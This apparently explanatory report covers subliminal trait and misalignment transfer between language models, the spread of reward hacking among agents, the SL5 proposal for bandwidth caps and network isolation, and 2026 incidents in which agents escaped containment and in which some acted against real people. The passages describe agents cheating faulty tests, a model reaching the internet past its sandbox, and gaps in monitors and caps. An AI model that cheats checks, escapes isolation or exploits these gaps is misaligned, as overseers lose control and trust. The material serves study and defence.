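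Training on numbers might change a model's answers for other reasons, so a control student trains on lists from a teacher with no favourite animal or tree. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the controls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

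Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, which gave malicious-seeming answers. Scientific American reports that they also filtered out numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. A similar later experiment, *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), banned 187, 13, 420 and 69 as well. Cloud and colleagues' students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. In another version, the students trained on the teacher's written reasoning. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, control students that trained on similar reasoning from aligned teachers did not become misaligned, so training on this kind of reasoning doesn't by itself explain the change.

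The format filter restricts little, as the capacity formula shows. In a typical version of the experiment, the student trains on 10,000 replies, each with up to ten numbers from 0 to 999. Each reply can carry about 100 bits (10 × log2 1,000), so the whole set can carry about 125 kilobytes. Picking one favourite out of ten animals takes only 3.3 bits.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), notes from a lecture at MIT, says the effect is best understood as amplifying tendencies the student already has. The student doesn't have to learn what an owl is. Each list is very slightly more likely to come from an owl-loving model than from a neutral one, and thousands of these differences add up. This differs from the steganography that guards have to worry about because the teacher isn't deliberately encrypting a message.

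### Why the starting model matters

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this.

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's own training changes them by a small amount d. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each part of the output changes when each weight changes. One small training step to make the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by

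ηJᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To check whether this step goes in the same direction as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The result is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student partly towards the teacher or sideways, never away from it. This is true even if the teacher's change was about owls and the student copies only numbers. If the two models start with different weights, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, and the argument no longer works.

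Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* summarises the paper's conclusion as applying to all neural networks that share a starting point. But the theorem gives only the direction of the change, not its size, so the effect can be too small to notice. It also covers only a single small training step. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many steps and finds that part of the alignment between teacher and student survives.

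*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a simple experiment that isolates the effect. It uses two small networks, a teacher and a student, each with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student sees only random noise and learns to copy the teacher's three spare outputs. Although it never trains on a digit, it recognises digits much better than chance. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the ability transferred only when both networks had the same starting weights.

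### Transfer between different models

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a skill could pass between models in the same way. The teacher learned to count letters in words and then answered ordinary questions unrelated to counting. A student that started as the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, but remained far below the teacher's 97.6 per cent accuracy. A student from a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as before training.

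These results suggested a simple precaution: using a different base model for the student. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that number lists can also pass a preference between different models, though usually much more weakly. They trained thousands of small student models and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Chance alone would rarely put more than 5 per cent of students in this group.

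| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows cover the Pythia family of models, and the last pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo. Some effects were much larger than the medians. One student with different starting weights and data order gained 61.1 points. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so ordinary training might pass on less.

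Developers often train a student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, rather than only on the words the teacher chose. These probabilities carry much more information than a filtered list of numbers, because they include the teacher's slightly higher probability for "bear" even in text that never mentions bears. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can also pass to a student when the teacher only scores text that the student wrote.

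### Replications and disagreements

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original effect but found that it varied widely. In one model, Qwen, number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming Trump as the student's favourite politician from about 0.06 to 78 per cent. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that loved those animals. A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

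They also tested a narrower format, replacing three-digit numbers with one-digit ones. This cuts the maximum information the lists can carry by two thirds, so they expected the effect to weaken, but it grew stronger for almost every animal. They suggest that a smaller set of numbers may concentrate the signal. In the digit-recognising network, however, Li and colleagues found that fewer spare outputs meant less transfer. Capacity still limits how much the data can carry, but above a few bits it is evidently a poor guide to whether a preference will pass between models.

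Removing the order of the numbers may work better. Earlier researchers found that shuffling numbers between replies sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. A guard removes information in a similar way when it rewrites every message with its fields in a fixed order. But removing order isn't dependable. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random numbers still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

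Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on a particular training method. Many use LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4 per cent of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9 per cent without them.

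*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, found the effect with every size of LoRA add-on and when training all the weights. The author adjusted the size of the training steps and used up to a million examples instead of 10,000. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights. The effect therefore isn't specific to LoRA, although small LoRA experiments may make it look easier to produce than it is.

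### How the signal might work

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a fixed shift in the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in a certain direction, and training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. Reversing this shift in trained students removed more than half of the cat-loving behaviour. Different models represent the same idea differently, which would explain why the signal transfers poorly between them.

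The link between cats and particular numbers seems to be mostly accidental. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. The noise should have weakened it if the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. The result helps explain why banning numbers like 666 did so little.

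Testing the student afterwards can also miss a change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained only on numbers began to represent unrelated images as closer to the subject of the teacher's trait, even if the teacher hated that subject. Students of teachers that hated owls never named the owl as their favourite animal, so asking about favourites would not have revealed the change.

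### Training on data and reading it

Cloud and colleagues also checked whether a model could find the trait by reading the lists. Hadley and Gultepe note that neither asking other models to judge the data nor putting it in a model's prompt as examples revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists, but it did barely better than guessing. More specialised tools may do better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's instruction from the data, even for data that hardly changed the students trained on it.

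A filter on training data and a schema on messages can enforce the same rule, such as "ten numbers from 0 to 999", but they protect against different things. Training repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to make its output more like the teacher's, and those adjustments can affect its answers on any subject. When a planner reads a score from a quarantined model, the planner's weights stay fixed. The score can still mislead the planner, but the theorem doesn't apply, because nothing is moving the planner's weights towards the quarantined model's.

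Subliminal learning is therefore strong evidence against relying on a format filter to clean training data, but not direct evidence against using schemas at run time. Screening training data for its meaning also has limits. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

However, messages can later become training data. Suppose the air base's checker is a language model, and engineers train its replacement on 10,000 of its old verdicts. If both checkers start as the same model and the old one is misaligned, its verdicts might pass on some of that misalignment. None of these experiments used messages as restricted as a choice among three verdicts. A teacher also has much less freedom when giving correct verdicts than when making up numbers, so checking the verdicts against the schedule before training should reduce the risk.

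### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour by reading each other's work, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with a plan set out in advance. They involved 20,111 agents and six leading models, though about four fifths of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each piece.

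| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |
| A network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| A network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

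In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated, and each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Warnings worked less well once the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

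The cheating didn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of fault, so the rates may be very different on other kinds of tasks.

The agents exchanged much richer messages than a narrow interface would allow. They could read complete programs and accept-or-reject labels, and in some experiments also notes and free-text chat. None of the experiments limited messages to a schema. A schema that passed only scores or verdicts would probably slow the spread, because it would keep out the code that shows how to cheat.

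Restricting messages between agents might not stop cheating altogether. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty. Those agents also saw their teammates' code, but a message saying only "rejected" might have a similar effect. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading, which would be a first step towards testing restricted messages.

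## Bandwidth limits and network isolation around frontier models

A schema is little help with a model that writes research plans, code or long answers, because these need free text. A designer can still limit how much text leaves the system and which networks the model can reach. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, have a particular reason to set these limits, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Those weights can fill a terabyte or more.

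*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that uses both bandwidth limits and network isolation. Its authors wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators and government security specialists. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The standard compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

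The document is a proposal, labelled version 0.1 and "preliminary draft", and its writers expect to change it significantly. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special chips. The goal is for a company to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

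### An enclave inside an isolated network

The draft's outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. Within it, encrypted links can connect offices and data centres in different cities. Each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

Inside this network, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the weights of the most sensitive models. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training and running the models, takes place in an enclave. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively.

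Research would be very slow if every experiment had to meet that standard. The draft therefore lets AI models write and run experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves but within the SL5 Network. Code that no person has fully reviewed can run there, but it has no direct access to the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues also require the buildings' rooms to have filtered power and shielding against radio signals. They forbid wireless devices and require two authorised people to be present at all times.

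Current AI chips don't meet the requirements in Thiergart and colleagues' draft. They don't fully keep the weights secret from the computer that houses them, and they lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, which combine individually permitted operations to leak data.

### The arithmetic of an outbound cap

The enclave still has to send out the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast any data can leave, so that even an attacker who controls every computer in the enclave can't raise the limit. Because the limit applies to all outgoing data, the hardware doesn't need to recognise stolen data.

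They leave the actual limit open, because it depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. Suppose it is one megabit per second and the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying them out would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds,

which is about 93 days. An ordinary gigabit connection could do it in a little over two hours. The cap gives the owner three months to notice the theft, and longer if legitimate output takes up much of the connection. The calculation should use the smallest copy of the model that would still be useful to a thief, which may be smaller than the original.

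Ten kilobytes of text, a few pages, would take 0.08 seconds to send under the same cap, and a 256-bit encryption key about a quarter of a millisecond. To make ten kilobytes take 93 days as well, the owner would have to lower the cap to one bit every 100 seconds, and the model could send out almost nothing useful. Moskowitz and Kang object to judging a channel by its long-run average because a short secret may get out before the average matters, and their objection applies to this cap too.

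This gap is serious because the draft's critical assets include weights and also research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. If the key ideas behind a new training method fit in a 100-megabyte folder of code and notes, an attacker could transfer the folder out in 13 minutes. Other measures, such as access controls and staff vetting, have to protect this material.

Before the draft, RAND, an American research organisation, had already recommended physical limits on bandwidth in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* credits the same report with introducing SL5, its highest security level. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic from the systems that hold its models' weights, as part of the stronger security it introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and said it expected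 to tighten them. It did not publish the rate, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for its models.

### Keeping the output small

Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap assumes the weights are substantially larger than the output that needs to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the owner needs other controls.

Whether a bandwidth cap can protect a model's weights depends on how the company uses the model. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, they would produce 16 megabits per second. A cap high enough for all of that output would also let out a terabyte of weights in less than six days.

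The draft suggests several ways to reduce the output:

- remove the "thinking" that a model writes before its answer;
- combine results, or extract only the necessary information, before sending them;
- move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave;
- send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out.

If nine tenths of the agents' tokens were thinking, removing those tokens would cut their output to 1.6 megabits per second, and with the cap at that level the theft would take 58 days. But a model's written reasoning helps detect bad intentions. If it stayed in the enclave, any monitor that reads it would have to run there too, and every additional program in the enclave needs testing and signing.

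Sending out only a plan saves the most bandwidth, since a plan for an experiment may be only a few kilobytes long. But the models outside will act on the plan, and a bandwidth cap limits only its length, so sabotage in the plan could still get through.

### Training across several sites

Companies increasingly want to train one model in several data centres at once, and the cap makes this very hard. During such training, the sites repeatedly exchange weight updates, which can be as large as the model. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte update would take 93 days to send, as long as a stolen copy of the same size, and hardware can't distinguish the two.

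The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the cap. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train separately and exchange updates once a day on such media. They acknowledge that this might be infeasible and ask for better ideas. They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

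Physical media have carried malware into isolated networks, as the infections of 2008 and ESET's survey showed. Encrypting a drive would protect the weights if someone stole it in transit, but it wouldn't stop malware that was already on the drive. Staff would therefore need to check incoming drives as carefully as any other source of data.

### A staging area for incoming data

An isolated network still needs new training data, software and documents. Under the draft, everything from outside first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for poisoned training data, hidden instructions and other content meant to manipulate a model. Material that passes can move inside. Anything that fails, or that the tools can't process properly, goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a large enough sample to check how well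 the tools work.

The owner also records which version of the screening software checked each item. When the software improves, staff can rescreen items that only an older version checked. This could limit later damage, but it can't undo the effect of bad data on a model that has already trained on it.

The staging area resembles a guard, but no complete list of valid values exists for text, pictures and code from the internet. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. They require companies to fund research on better detectors but don't promise that it will succeed.

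Limiting the amount of incoming data wouldn't solve this either, because a hostile document can be short. The staging area does prevent unscreened data from reaching the internal systems directly, so the detectors can at least examine everything. Until the detectors improve, the design protects much better against the theft of weights than against sabotage through incoming data.

### Models that try to leave

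Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. They expect defences against foreign states to overlap substantially with those against misaligned models. This version of their draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI, though later versions probably will.

For the weights, that seems right. A misaligned model that wants to copy itself out of the enclave faces the same 93 days as a spy. But it could do harm without leaving. The draft's main use case is a company whose AI does most of its AI research, so a misaligned model could give researchers false results, or write experiments that run on the less restricted machines outside the enclave. All of this would look like ordinary work and fit easily under the cap.

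### OpenAI's September pause

In 2026 several AI agents got past their isolation, and OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of its own failures. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises them. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls separating them from the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also exchanged messages through a shared internal service.

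OpenAI tightened its rules in response. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also required stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code, and designed its network controls so that no single compromise could open a path to the internet.

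These changes weren't enough, as Kahn reported the following month in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). On 20 September, an agent training on a web search task was supposed to see only an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the structured argument for why the training was safe, had assumed both that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

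TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent's training run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's August procedure for serious alerts had given staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity.

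The agent was apparently looking for help with a research question, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it tried to copy its weights. Only a completely closed boundary would have stopped the agent. A bandwidth cap would have made no difference, because a 500-character question takes only four milliseconds to send at one megabit per second.

OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a new run with more alignment work. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a distant goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour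 that is hard to predict.

### Layers of isolation and a faster halt

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research. According to 日本時事新聞, a sandbox restricts what each model can access, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and an outer boundary cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, so a single mistake should no longer be enough to break containment.

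OpenAI also had its strongest models attack these boundaries. According to the headings of its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The results suggest that expert engineers, working under close scrutiny after two failures, still left gaps that a capable model could find. Further tests may find more, and future models may find gaps that today's models miss.

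The other main change is a central system that can stop any research model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay exists because the infrastructure that runs the models briefly stores each permission to run instead of checking it every time, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The system acts on this infrastructure, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into their programs. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too.

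Stopping a model quickly and limiting its bandwidth complement each other. The table shows the most data that could leave through an open connection before a halt, with and without a one-megabit-per-second cap.

| Time until the halt | One gigabit per second | One megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 4.4 gigabytes | 4.4 megabytes |
| 15 minutes to detect, then 35 seconds | 117 gigabytes | 117 megabytes |
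| 2.5 hours | 1.1 terabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |

Without a cap, an agent with access to a terabyte of weights could send all of them out during a delay as long as September's. With the cap, it could send out about a thousandth of them in the same time. Even the fastest halt in the table would come far too late to stop it from sending out a password or a page of notes.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or program decides to intervene. In September, the long delay came after the alert, when the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI says its monitoring now covers everything its frontier models do in research and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet. How much faster the next halt will be depends mostly on whether this automatic stop works.

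### Where the isolation ends

Some developers give models internet access on purpose, which leaves no network boundary to break. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use the internet in a test of their hacking abilities, because real attackers would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It could resume most of its testing around the end of September.

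Once a model has passed OpenAI's tests for use by staff, the company lets it reach the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests and on monitoring, which still covers everything the model does and focuses on attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

The SL5 draft would keep models cut off from the outside world for longer, both during training and while a company's own staff use them. This would have prevented the September incident and many others like it, but staff would have to do without live web searches and any online service that the company couldn't copy into the network. OpenAI accepts more exposure partly because it wants to see how a model behaves in real work before deciding whether to release it.
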